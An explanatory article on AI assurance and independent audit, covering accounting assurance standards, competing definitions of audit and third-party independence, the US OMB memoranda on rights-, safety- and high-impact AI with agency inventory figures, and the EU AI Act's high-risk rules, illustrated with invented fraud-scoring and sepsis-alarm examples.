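# AI assurance and independent audit of systems that affect rights or safety

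## What assurance, audit and certification mean

AI assurance means gathering and judging evidence that an AI system does what someone claims it does, and reporting the result to people who must rely on it. Most of the demand comes from uses in which a wrong output can deprive someone of a job, a benefit payment or medical treatment, or kill them, and in which the people affected cannot inspect the system themselves. Accountants, standards bodies, governments and academic researchers use conflicting terms for this work. In *Assessing AI*, a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil-liberties organisation, Bogen (2025) warned that people use "auditing", "impact assessment", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably so often that the terms risk losing their meaning. Anyone who reads that a system has passed an independent audit therefore has to find out who examined it,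 which part they examined and against what requirements.

### Two invented examples

A benefits agency that receives 100,000 claims for housing support a year might use a model, built by its own staff, to score each new claim for likely fraud. The agency would hold payment on the 2,000 highest-scoring claims until an investigator had looked at them, so an honest claimant with a high score would wait for the rent money. The statement "the model works" is too vague to test. It could be made testable by specifying that investigators confirm fraud in at least half of the held claims, that honest claimants of different ethnic groups face about the same chance of a hold, and that an investigator decides every held claim within 14 days on the evidence in the file, whatever the score.

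Another example is a hospital that buys an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every hour the software reads each patient's pulse, temperature, blood pressure and laboratory results from the electronic record, estimates the patient's probability of developing sepsis, and alerts a nurse if the estimate passes a threshold. Here "works as claimed" could mean that the alarm goes off for at least 80% of patients who develop sepsis, and at least three hours before a doctor diagnoses it; that at least one alert in four is correct; and that a nurse reaches the patient within 15 minutes. The fraud model affects people's rights and the alarm affects their safety, and governments most often demand extra checks on systems with these two kinds of effect.

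### The parts of an assurance engagement

The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) traces the word "assurance" to accountancy, and accountants still define it most exactly. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), an international standard for accountants from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), covers assurance on matters other than past financial accounts, such as a company's compliance with a law. It involves three parties. The responsible party answers for the thing being examined. The practitioner, or assessor, gathers evidence and concludes how well that thing meets the criteria for the assessment. The intended users read the conclusion and act on it. ICAEW, the institute of chartered accountants for England and Wales, says at least one intended user must be someone other than the responsible party.

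For the fraud model, the agency is the responsible party, an audit firm could be the practitioner, and the users would include claimants, legislators and judges. If the agency's data team tested the model and showed the results only to the agency's director, accountants would not call even a good test assurance, because no outsider would receive a conclusion to rely on. They also distinguish assurance from consulting, in which the adviser and client agree on the scope and the work generally serves only the client.

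The result of an assessment depends on its criteria, and the department's guide says that "without standards we have advice, not assurance". The board's notes to the standard, reprinted in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2015), give the example of customer satisfaction. One company might count the complaints it has resolved and another the customers who come back within three months, and the two measures will give different results. The choice of measure also matters for the fraud model. Suppose that 4,000 of the 100,000 claims are in fact fraudulent and that investigators confirm fraud in 1,200 of the 2,000 held claims. Sixty per cent of the holds were then justified, which beats the agency's claim of half, but the model caught only 30 per cent of the fraud. An assessor who reports "good accuracy" without naming the measure therefore tells the user very little.

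The IAASB also distinguishes engagements by who does the measuring. In an attestation engagement, another party measures and the practitioner checks the result. For example, the agency might publish its 60 per cent figure and an audit firm might test whether it is right. In a direct engagement, the practitioner does the measuring, so the firm would go through the held claims and produce its own figure.

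### Limited and reasonable assurance

A practitioner can give two levels of assurance, which differ in how much risk the practitioner accepts of approving a materially wrong statement. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner reduces that risk to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion, such as "in our view, the agency's figures are correct". For limited assurance, the practitioner accepts a higher risk, does less work, and reports only whether they found anything to suggest that the figures are materially wrong.

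At the benefits agency, a firm providing limited assurance might interview investigators, review quarterly totals of held and confirmed claims, and ask staff about any unusual jump. For reasonable assurance, the firm would examine more held claims, check whether the evidence in the case files supports each finding of fraud, and test the agency's controls over its records. It would also work out beforehand what the monthly figures should be, precisely enough to expose a material error.

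The IAASB splits the risk into three parts: the figures may be wrong to begin with, the agency's own checks may fail to catch the error, and the practitioner's tests may also miss it. The practitioner controls only the last of these. The board leaves the weighing of these risks to professional judgement and sets no percentage for either level of assurance. Limited assurance can range from just enough to raise users' confidence to a degree that is "clearly more than inconsequential" to just short of reasonable assurance. Because that range is so wide, the practitioner has to summarise the procedures in the report, and readers need the summary to judge how much confidence to place in the conclusion. Reasonable assurance also falls short of certainty, because practitioners test samples and much of their evidence is "persuasive rather than conclusive". Criteria that are unsuitable for one level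 are unsuitable for the other, so neither level can make up for bad criteria.

According to the board's notes, the choice between levels depends on how much harm a mistaken conclusion would do to users. By that reasoning, a hospital has good grounds to ask for reasonable assurance on a sepsis alarm. The EU's Digital Services Act also uses the accountants' phrase. It requires large online platforms to undergo a yearly independent audit that gives "a reasonable level of assurance" about their compliance, as *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) recounts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a separate scale of AI Assurance Levels for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Whether an AI auditor can yet give reasonable assurance in the accountants' sense depends on the subject. According to the UK government's *Trusted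 third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), technical standards for AI systems and for the people who assure them are still being developed, so for many claims the auditor has no settled criteria to apply.

### Neighbouring terms

Evaluation is the broadest of these terms, covering any measurement or judgement of a system, by anyone and for any purpose, including a developer's private test run.

An impact assessment is a documented account of a system's purpose, benefits, risks and safeguards, usually written by the organisation that makes or uses the system. Assessors try to foresee effects on areas such as equality, human rights and data protection, and may finish without a verdict. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) distinguishes audits from impact assessments on this ground, because an external audit has to end in a determination, such as pass or fail, that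 other people can act on. Bogen explains that open-ended inquiry can uncover harms nobody had listed, while a test against one defined measure is better at forcing a specific decision. The benefits agency's impact assessment might show that several families at one address tend to get high scores. An audit could then test whether such families wait longer for their money, provided somebody has first written down how much longer is too long.

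In most uses of the word, an audit is a systematic examination of a system or organisation against stated criteria, ending in a reported conclusion. Assurance is broader, and the UK government treats auditing as one specialism within it, alongside activities such as risk assessment and performance testing.

Certification and accreditation are formal statements that may follow an assessment. *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary published by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines certification as a third party's statement that a product, process, person or organisation fulfils specified requirements. When the maker issues the statement, it is called a "declaration". Accreditation is a third party's formal statement that a certifying or testing body is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of work. A certifier might therefore certify the sepsis alarm,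 and an accreditation body might accredit the certifier. ISO/IEC add that a statement of conformity does not by itself create a legal guarantee.

### Where the definitions of audit conflict

Much of the disagreement over "audit" comes from the term's two origins. One is the financial audit, in which the company must hand over its records. The other is the audit study, which social scientists used from the 1960s to test whether US employers and lenders obeyed new civil rights laws. In an audit study, the researcher works from outside. In Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026), the computer scientist Danaé Metaxa traces AI audits to the audit study and describes auditors as probing a system, measuring its outputs and inferring how it behaves, usually without the company's cooperation. Metaxa's early example is SABRE, the booking system that American Airlines developed in 1960. Rival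 airlines noticed that their flights were repeatedly missing from its search results and compiled the evidence. The US Civil Aeronautics Board opened an investigation in 1983 and eventually banned such "display bias".

A 2026 MIT Press book by the Marquand House Collective, whose members include Metaxa, defines an audit as "a rigorous and systematic evaluation" of the claims, expectations or standards that apply to an AI system (quoted in Diakopoulos, *Auditing AI Behavior*, 2026). The Berkman Klein Center's *Auditing AI* (2026) presents the book as a roadmap for using audits to change products and policy. The book's definition does not include independence, although the collective treats it as a main issue in deciding who should audit. ISO/IEC also define an audit by its method, an objective evaluation against requirements fixed in advance, and define independence separately.

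Other writers include independence in the definition. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) calls an audit a "systematic, independent, and evidence-based evaluation". Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, require an independent assessment of a named target with accountability as its aim, but they count even a unit inside the company as independent if it is adequately separate from the engineers who built the system. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* also requires formal access to the system, which would exclude the SABRE inquiry and most of the work that Metaxa describes.

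The meaning of "assurance" has shifted as well. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) present a toolkit for outside assessors and distinguish assurance from audit. They see audits as retrospective, punitive and concerned with outcomes, whereas assurance also covers the process of building a system, continues throughout its life and helps its makers improve it. They say this distinction comes from accounting, but the IAASB classes audits of financial accounts as one kind of assurance, and some of the continuing work with stakeholders that Kim and colleagues have in mind looks closer to what the IAASB calls consulting. Diakopoulos, by contrast, suggests "evaluation" or "assurance" for cases in which a product team examines its own product.

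No authority can settle how the word "audit" is used. It is safer to use it only for an examination against criteria, and to treat the auditor's independence as a separate fact that readers of any audit report need to establish.

### First, second and third parties

The usual labels for independence are first-, second- and third-party assessment. Under ISO/IEC's definitions, the maker or provider carries out a first-party assessment, someone with a user's interest in the object carries out a second-party assessment, and someone independent of the provider and without a user's interest carries out a third-party assessment. A hospital that tests an alarm before buying it is a second party. Consumer groups and the regulators who enforce consumer-protection law are also second parties, because they represent users. A consultant who audits on the provider's behalf and under its control is doing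 first-party work, even if the provider doesn't employ them.

Part of the AI literature goes by contracts instead. In *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a second-party auditor is a contractor of the developer, the large accounting firms included, and only an organisation with no contract counts as a third party. Birhane and colleagues call every auditor who has a contract with the audit target "internal", even the "independent auditors" of the Digital Services Act. The same people examining the fraud model thus receive different labels:

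| Who examines the fraud model | ISO/IEC | *Addressing the regulatory gap* | Birhane and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency's own audit unit | First party | First party | Internal |
| A consultant under the agency's control | First party | Second party | Internal |
| An independent firm that the agency pays | Third party | Second party | Internal |
| University researchers without a contract | Third party | Third party | External |

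The row for the paid independent firm causes the most confusion, because many commercial audits are of that kind. A firm can truthfully advertise a "third-party audit" in ISO/IEC's sense to readers who think the phrase means the auditor wasn't paid. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from September 2026, uses "third-party AI assessment" for any assessment, evaluation, audit or verification by outsiders. This helps in comparing policy proposals but doesn't specify whether the outsiders are paid.

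### The model, the system in use and the organisation

Audits also differ in what they examine. Diakopoulos separates the technical model, the application in its setting and the governance around it. Birhane and colleagues reviewed 341 academic studies from 2018 to 2022 and found audits of datasets, models and products, as well as "ecosystem" audits of the people and institutions around a system. For example, one team held workshops on child-welfare algorithms with front-line workers and affected families. For most purposes, it is enough to distinguish between audits of the model, the system in use and the organisation's management.

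The sepsis alarm shows how much results for the three can differ. An assessor runs the model on stored records from three other hospitals. Of 600 patients who developed sepsis, the model flags 510 in time, or 85 per cent, and passes. At the hospital that bought the alarm, laboratory results reach the electronic record two hours late, and nurses on the busiest ward have silenced the alerts because so many were false. The alarm goes off in time for 55 of the next 100 patients there who develop sepsis, and a nurse arrives within 15 minutes for 30 of them, so the system in use fails even though it contains the same model.

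A third assessor audits how the hospital manages AI, checking whether it has named a person responsible for the alarm, keeps a log of faults and reviews every software update. The hospital does all three and passes. Unless the criteria include the alarm's results on the ward, the assessor has no reason to look for the 70 of the 100 patients who went without a timely response. Conversely, a hospital could have excellent results this year but nobody in charge of updates. The vendor's next release could end those good results, and an audit of the ward's results would not reveal that risk.

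There is little evidence that good management leads to better systems, though it presumably does on average. Kim and colleagues examine both process and outcomes because each gives only a partial signal of quality. They say it is widely accepted that how an organisation designs and governs a system affects how the system behaves, but acknowledge that confirming this would take long-running studies across several fields.

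## How US federal agencies decide which AI affects rights or safety

No government has the staff to examine every AI system closely, so officials need a rule for choosing the ones that matter most. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management policy for federal agencies, has issued two such rules since 2024. They cover AI that agencies build or buy for their own work, and don't bind state governments or private companies. Congress told OMB in 2020 to write guidance on agencies' use of AI, and in 2023 President Biden required the guidance to set minimum safeguards for uses that affect rights or safety (Friedler and Selbst, 2025, *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*).

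### The two categories of 2024

On 28 March 2024 OMB issued *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a memorandum whose short name is M-24-10. It defined rights-impacting AI as AI whose output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action about a specific person or organisation. The decision or action also had to have a legal, material, binding or similarly significant effect on civil rights, civil liberties or privacy; on equal opportunities, such as fair access to housing, credit or work; or on the ability to obtain critical government services, such as healthcare and social services.

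The definition of safety-impacting AI was wider because it included AI whose output produces an action without a decision in between, and because it required only the potential for a significant effect on safety. It covered effects on human life and well-being, including mental health; the climate and environment; critical infrastructure, including voting systems; and strategic assets such as classified information.

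OMB told agencies that no system is too simple to count as AI. Friedler and Selbst point to a health-risk score at the Department of Veterans Affairs that uses logistic regression, a statistical method much older than the current AI boom. But the definition excluded software that only follows human-written rules. A rule to hold every claim above $5,000 would not have counted as AI, even if it delayed rent money for the same families as the fraud model. The safeguards also did not cover intelligence agencies or national security systems.

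OMB attached two lists of fourteen purposes each so that agencies didn't have to argue every case from the definitions. The safety list included dams, power grids, traffic control, self-driving vehicles and hazardous chemicals. The rights list included policing, immigration, tenant screening, hiring, lending, child protection and the detection of benefit fraud. Medical uses appeared on both lists in the same words, so a sepsis alarm in a federal veterans' hospital would have counted as both rights- and safety-impacting. A listed use was presumed to affect rights or safety if the agency expected the AI to "control or significantly influence" the outcome, which is a weaker test than serving as a principal basis for it.

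Only an agency's chief AI officer, a senior official each agency had to appoint within 60 days, could rebut the presumption, and the officer could not delegate the decision. The officer had to write a risk assessment of the specific system in its setting, explain why the system didn't meet the definition, and report the decision to OMB within 30 days. The agency had to publish a summary of the decision and certify every year that it still held.

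Two other provisions let agencies delay or waive safeguards without changing a system's classification. OMB could grant one extension of up to a year if an agency explained why it could not comply in time, how it was managing the risks in the meantime and how it would come into compliance. An agency's chief AI officer could also waive one or more requirements for a particular system after finding in writing that compliance would increase the overall risk to rights or safety or would unacceptably impede critical operations.

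### The required safeguards

OMB gave agencies until 1 December 2024 to apply nine practices to AI in either category, or stop using it:

1. Write an impact assessment covering the purpose, expected benefit, risks and quality of the data.
2. Test the AI under conditions close to those of real use.
3. Have someone who did not develop the system evaluate it.
4. Monitor it for declining performance and for changes in its effects on people.
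5. Review the risks at least once a year and after significant changes, with fresh tests.
6. Reduce new risks as they emerge, and stop using the AI if they remain unacceptable.
7. Train and assess the staff who operate it.
8. Identify the decisions that the AI may not take without additional human oversight.
9. Publish a plain-language description, and tell people when a service they are dealing with relies on AI.

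Under the first two, agencies were not supposed to use a system unless its benefits meaningfully outweighed its risks and tests showed that it would deliver those benefits. An agency that had bought a system without getting its code or data could test it by sending it queries and studying the answers, or by giving the vendor test cases and getting back the results.

Rights-impacting AI needed six more practices:

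1. Measure whether the AI performs significantly differently across demographic groups, and mitigate discrimination.
2. Consult affected communities and seek feedback from the public.
3. Keep monitoring for discrimination once the AI is in use.
4. Notify people when the AI leads to an adverse decision about them.
5. Give people who want to contest such a decision a human review and, where appropriate, a remedy.
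6. Let people opt out in favour of a human, where practicable.

The first of these covered data that could stand in for race or age, as well as data that recorded them directly. For the fraud model, the agency would have had to check whether a claimant's postcode, for example, could serve as a proxy for race, and whether the model relied on it. If the agency couldn't adequately mitigate a risk of unlawful discrimination, it had to stop using the model for decisions.

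### One high-impact category in 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and told OMB to revise the memorandum. On 3 April 2025 OMB replaced it with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), which merged the two categories into one. AI is now high-impact if its output serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of six interests:

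- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets or resources

The environment is no longer listed as a separate interest. The new list of presumed uses has fifteen entries and omits elections, emotion detection, child custody and the whole entry on education, which had covered software that detects cheating or influences admissions. Some of these uses can still qualify under the general definition, which retains education and civil rights. Friedler and Selbst conclude that the memoranda cover largely the same systems.

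The change in the presumption's wording may matter more than the shorter list. Under M-24-10, a listed use fell under the presumption if the AI would significantly influence the outcome, and to rebut it, the chief AI officer had to show that the AI was not a principal basis. Under M-25-21, the presumption applies only to AI that "serves as a principal basis", so an agency must decide whether the AI is a principal basis before it can apply the presumption. The presumption is also easier to rebut, because any "appropriate agency official" can make the determination and notify the chief AI officer in writing, and OMB sees the document only if it asks. Agencies must still publish summaries.

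The new memorandum reduced the safeguards to seven practices: testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, staff training, human oversight, appeals and public feedback. Agencies had 365 days to document them and must stop using high-impact AI that does not comply. Waivers are still available on the same grounds as before, but the memorandum has no procedure for extensions.

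| Duty | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Stop using AI that doesn't comply | Yes | Yes |
| Impact assessment | Yes | Yes, with a cost analysis and the signature of the official who accepts the risk |
| Tests for disparities between groups | Explicit duty for rights-impacting AI | No explicit duty; agencies monitor for effects that may break civil rights law, "where feasible" |
| Notice of an adverse decision | Rights-impacting AI | None |
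| Notice that a service relies on AI | Both categories | None, except in some pilots |
| Opt-out in favour of a human | Rights-impacting AI, with exceptions | None, except in some pilots |
| Human review and appeal | Rights-impacting AI | All high-impact AI, "when appropriate" |
| Public involvement | Consultation with affected communities | An option to submit feedback |
| Pilots | No exemption | Exempt under four conditions |

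The merger extended protection in one respect, because people harmed by a system that agencies would once have classed only as safety-impacting now have a claim to human review. The exemption for pilots reduces that protection. A pilot must be limited in scale and duration, the chief AI officer must certify and track it, and the agency must apply the seven practices where practicable. People who may interact with the AI must be able to opt in or out "when possible", with enough notice to choose. A claimant could therefore have a choice during a pilot but lose it when the agency adopts the system permanently.

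### The case for and against the merger

OMB defended the shorter rules as less burdensome. It wanted the fewest requirements that would make AI trustworthy, written so that agencies could understand and carry them out, with precautions proportionate to the risk. The old scheme had some duplication, such as the two identical entries for medical uses. A single category also spares an agency from deciding whether a medical risk score mainly threatens a patient's safety or access to care. The EU's AI Act likewise puts threats to safety and to fundamental rights in one "high-risk" category.

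Civil-liberties groups were less concerned about the merger itself than about the protections that might be dropped with it. In March 2025, while OMB was still revising the memorandum, a coalition led by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2025) urged it to keep the plain-language inventory of AI uses and the notices to people whom AI had negatively affected. OMB kept the inventory and dropped the notices. Friedler and Selbst see the loss of notice and opt-out as a shift from individual rights towards managing risk in aggregate. Friedler contributed to the 2024 memorandum while working at the White House and so is not a neutral observer, but the deletions are plain in the text.

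The changes to the duties on discrimination are harder to interpret. The new memorandum is about a third shorter, and some of the old text was redundant once the categories had merged. But Friedler and Selbst note that the words "equity" and "bias" no longer appear, and that agencies no longer have to mitigate harmful disparities that are lawful. President Trump has also ordered the government to stop recognising disparate impact, the legal theory that a seemingly neutral practice can be discriminatory because it harms one group more than others.

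For the fraud model, that could determine whether anyone fixes a visible problem. The agency holds 800 honest claims a year. Suppose 400 come from a minority group with 24,000 honest claimants and the other 400 from the remaining 72,000. Honest claimants in the minority group are then three times as likely as other honest claimants to have their rent money delayed. The 2024 memorandum required the agency to look for such a gap and mitigate it if it was harmful. Under the 2025 version, an agency that shares the president's view of the law could conclude that the gap is legal and choose not to address it.

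Later guidance seems to have added to M-25-21 without changing its test for high-impact AI. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies certify common commercial AI products together but still requires them to report every high-impact use individually. According to *What OMB M-26-04 Means for Federal Agencies Deploying AI*, a guide from the software vendor Fiddler AI, another memorandum, M-26-04, requires agencies to include terms on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" in contracts for language models. That memorandum covers what agencies buy and appears not to change the definition of high-impact AI.

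### "Independent" means someone else in the agency

Both memoranda call for independent review, but neither requires an outside auditor. In M-24-10, OMB allowed the agency's chief AI officer, its AI oversight board or an existing test office to do the review. The reviewers had to read the impact assessment and test results and satisfy themselves that the system worked and that its benefits outweighed its risks. To ensure their independence, OMB required only that they had not been directly involved in developing the system. An agency could therefore have met the requirement by having its chief AI officer, whose duties also included promoting the use of AI, approve the system.

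M-25-21 makes the independent review part of the impact assessment and requires the reviewer to be "within the agency". The reviewer identifies concerns and gaps, and the official who accepts the risk must receive those comments before signing, but OMB doesn't require the official to resolve them. Under OMB's 2024 rules, yearly reviews had to involve someone outside both the development and the operation of the system. The reviewer now has to be outside only its development. At the benefits agency, the head of the fraud unit could now serve as the independent reviewer of the fraud model, as long as the head wasn't involved when the data team built it.

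An internal reviewer may know the programme better than any outsider and can catch a bad test or a missing data source. But international standards bodies call this a first-party assessment, and a claimant who reads that a system has passed "independent review" could easily think someone outside the agency reviewed it.

### Classifying the fraud model

Suppose the benefits agency is federal. It holds claims before anyone reads the files, so the score is a principal basis for the hold. The hold affects access to a critical government service, and fraud detection is on both memoranda's lists of uses presumed to qualify. The model therefore counted as rights-impacting in 2024 and counts as high-impact now.

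Losing the opt-out makes no difference to these claimants, because OMB had already exempted AI that agencies use solely to prevent, detect or investigate fraud. Losing notice could matter a great deal, because claimants can still ask for a human review, but those who know only that the rent money is late may not realise there is a decision to appeal. In 2024 OMB gave "deeming a transaction fraudulent" as an example of a decision that agencies had to tell people about. Other benefits laws may require notice, and the 2025 memorandum leaves them in force.

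The classification is harder if the agency abolishes the automatic hold and a caseworker instead reads each claim and decides whether to hold it, with the score displayed beside the file. OMB says that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so the caseworker's involvement doesn't settle the classification. It depends on how much the decision relies on the score, but neither memorandum defines "principal basis" in its list of terms.

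The agency could test whether the score is a principal basis for its decisions by hiding it on a random half of the 2,000 highest-scoring claims. Suppose caseworkers hold 750 of the 1,000 claims when they can see the score and 250 of the 1,000 when they can't. About two thirds of the holds then happen because of the score, and it would be hard to argue that it isn't a principal basis. If they instead hold 700 without the score, they are mostly reaching the same conclusion from the file, and the agency has a reasonable case for exemption. OMB doesn't require such an experiment, so an agency can declare that its staff "merely consult" a score without measuring how it affects their decisions.

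Friedler told FedScoop in *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* that the test makes little technical sense, because high-impact AI usually informs a person who then decides. Friedler would rather ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. That question is easier to answer, but it would also cover search tools and document summaries that have little effect on the result. Both memoranda use the phrase "a principal basis", so the score can qualify even when the decision also rests on other evidence. People often misquote the phrase as "the principal basis", and an official who applies that version will exempt many more systems.

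### What agencies reported

Most agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses each year. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies are exempt, so the totals leave out some of the most consequential systems. By 16 December 2024, agencies had listed more than 1,700 uses and classed 227 of them as rights-impacting, safety-impacting or both, according to the CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* (2024). OMB extended the first deadline for safeguards for 206 of the 227, or about nine in ten. Agencies most often asked for more time to carry out independent evaluations, mitigate emerging risks and complete impact assessments.

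*AI in Action*, by the federal chief information officer (Martorana, 2025), gave a more positive account of the same inventory. It reported that agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80 per cent of the flagged uses and independent evaluations for more than 70 per cent, and that nearly half of the rights-impacting uses had a process for appeals or opt-outs. These figures are compatible with the 206 extensions, because a system needed an extension if it lacked even one required practice. Missing assessments and evaluations could explain at most about 113 of the extensions, even if no system lacked both, so the rest must have been for other missing practices.

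Late submissions raised the totals to 2,133 uses by 23 January 2025, with 351 flagged as rights-impacting or safety-impacting, according to OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025). Its summary doesn't separate the two categories. The Department of Veterans Affairs had 145 of the 351 and the Department of Justice had 124. The Department of Health and Human Services listed 271 uses but flagged only four, and the Department of Transportation flagged none of its 66.

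In 2025 agencies reported more than 3,600 uses, of which 445 were high-impact. Government Executive (2026) found that Veterans Affairs accounted for 215 of these, including a tool that summarises clinical data and a voice assistant for its call centres. The flagged share fell from 16.5 per cent to 12.3 per cent, partly because NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425 after it began to include research projects. Without NASA, the 2025 share would be about 14 per cent.

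### Signs of misclassification

The best evidence on how agencies apply the new test comes from *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), by the Washington think tank Brookings. The researchers matched more than 1,000 uses across the two inventories by agency and name. In 2025, agencies kept the label on 175 (85 per cent) of the matched uses they had flagged in 2024 and removed it from 32. Nine of the 32 were law-enforcement tools at the Department of Justice, including software that helps FBI field offices triage threats. For more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that the AI was not a principal basis for a decision. Eight uses without the label in 2024 gained it in 2025, including tools for medical billing and diagnosis.

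Agencies also put 110 uses into a new class, "presumed high-impact but determined not to be", which is separate from the 445. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings study, told FedScoop that agencies gave the same reason for many of them, and called the principal-basis test "extremely narrow". Agencies may be exempting tools that really are marginal, or they may be describing influential ones as marginal to avoid the work. Determining which would take evidence of how staff use each tool, which the inventories don't contain.

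The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that the Small Business Administration had published no inventory until March 2026, FedScoop reports, although Congress made publication a legal requirement in 2022. GAO's *OMB Action Needed to Address Privacy-Related Gaps in Federal Guidance* (2026) criticised gaps in OMB's own privacy guidance. These reviews cover missing reports and incomplete guidance, so they don't show how often agencies put a system in the wrong category.

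### The April 2026 deadline

When OMB replaced the memorandum, it also moved the compliance deadline from December 2024 to 3 April 2026. Shortly after the new deadline, Brookings reported that more than 85 per cent of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the required information about their safeguards. An agency may have tested a system without filling in the form, but the public has no other way to check. Some agencies also updated their entries around the deadline.

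FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to meet the deadline for managing AI risk (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). Veterans Affairs had filled in the safeguard fields for all 90 of its high-impact uses in operation, and had withdrawn four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued any use that fell short. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that nobody had yet completed the independent review. The State Department gave no information about an appeal process for two high-impact uses.

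Other agencies removed the high-impact label from some systems. The Department of Energy did so for two Microsoft Copilot tools, and the Environmental Protection Agency for a records-management system. These decisions may well be right, since a general office assistant is rarely a principal basis for a decision. But an agency that removes the label shortly before a deadline also removes its duty to comply. Waivers were rare, though the Department of Energy had one exempting a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review.

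The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Commerce and Transportation had neither posted updated inventories nor answered FedScoop's questions. Homeland Security had been operating under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days. Its high-impact systems include Mobile Fortify, an app agents use to photograph people and check their identity against a biometric database.

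## How the European Union and US states define high-risk AI

The federal memoranda apply only to AI that US agencies use themselves. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers private companies as well as public bodies, and states such as Colorado and California have written their own rules for automated decisions about people. The Act allows high-risk systems but requires their providers, the companies or public bodies that develop them, to manage the risks, document the systems, and make them accurate and open to human oversight. Under the classification rules in the European Commission's *Article 6*, an online copy of that part of the Act, AI can qualify as high-risk either because it is in a product that EU safety law already regulates or because it has a use on a list of sensitive uses.

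### AI in regulated products

Annex I of the Act lists EU laws on products such as medical devices, lifts and toys. AI is high-risk under this route if it is a product covered by one of these laws or a safety component of such a product, and if that law requires a third party to assess the product before it goes on sale.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus, rewrote the definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or performance doesn't qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety. For example, software that stops a lift's doors closing on a passenger would qualify, but software that saves electricity by choosing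 where the empty lift waits usually wouldn't.

The omnibus also removed machinery from the Act's direct requirements, treating it like cars, trains and aircraft, which have their own safety laws. The Commission must add matching AI requirements to the machinery law, and they must apply by 2 August 2028.

### The list of sensitive uses

Annex III covers eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
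- education and training
- employment
- essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- justice and democratic processes

Most AI in these areas isn't high-risk, because only the specific uses listed under each area count. For essential services, for example, the listed uses are assessing eligibility for public benefits, scoring credit, pricing life and health insurance, and handling emergency calls. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treats the list as exhaustive.

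A system's inclusion on the high-risk list depends on its intended purpose, which the provider states in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. If a provider's terms of service exclude high-risk uses but its advertising promotes them, the European Commission would still classify the system as high-risk. The same applies to a general-purpose assistant whose provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently rule out the listed uses. A customer can also take on the provider's duties by changing a system's purpose, as a benefits agency would if it bought a general document sorter and used it to score claims for fraud.

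Adding a human decision-maker doesn't take a system off the high-risk list. The European Commission reasons that human involvement can't change a system's purpose, and that the Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems. It would also assess linked modules as one system, so a provider couldn't avoid the high-risk classification by putting a score and the decision based on it in separate programs.

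### The exemption in Article 6(3)

A system on the list is still exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The provider has to show that the system meets at least one of four conditions:

1. It performs a narrow procedural task.
2. It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
3. It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and isn't meant to replace or influence those decisions without proper human review.
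4. It does preparatory work for an assessment.

A system whose use is on the list is always high-risk if it profiles people, even if it meets one of these conditions. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things such as a person's finances, health, reliability or behaviour. This makes the exemption much less useful for scoring tools, because scoring a person usually involves profiling.

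The examples in the European Commission's *Essential Services* show which tools for handling benefits claims would count as high-risk. Software that translates a claimant's application is exempt, as is a chatbot that tells a caseworker the claimant's age. A chatbot that answers the caseworker's legal questions about the same claim is high-risk, because the answers influence the decision. A tool that summarises medical reports is exempt on the ground that the caseworker must review the relevant information in the reports. This last exemption is less convincing, because people use summaries to avoid reading the originals, and a summary that omits a diagnosis could decide the claim.

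A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasoning before it sells or starts using the system, show the document to national authorities on request, and register the system in an EU database. The omnibus kept these duties but shortened the public entry. The entry will still name the condition the provider relies on, such as the tool being "preparatory", but no longer has to summarise the provider's reasons. National market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules, can overrule the provider, and the Act allows fines for misclassifying a system to avoid the requirements.

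### Impact assessments under Article 27

Some deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system, must write a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use it. This duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI to score credit or price life and health insurance. It covers only systems listed in Annex III, excluding those for critical infrastructure.

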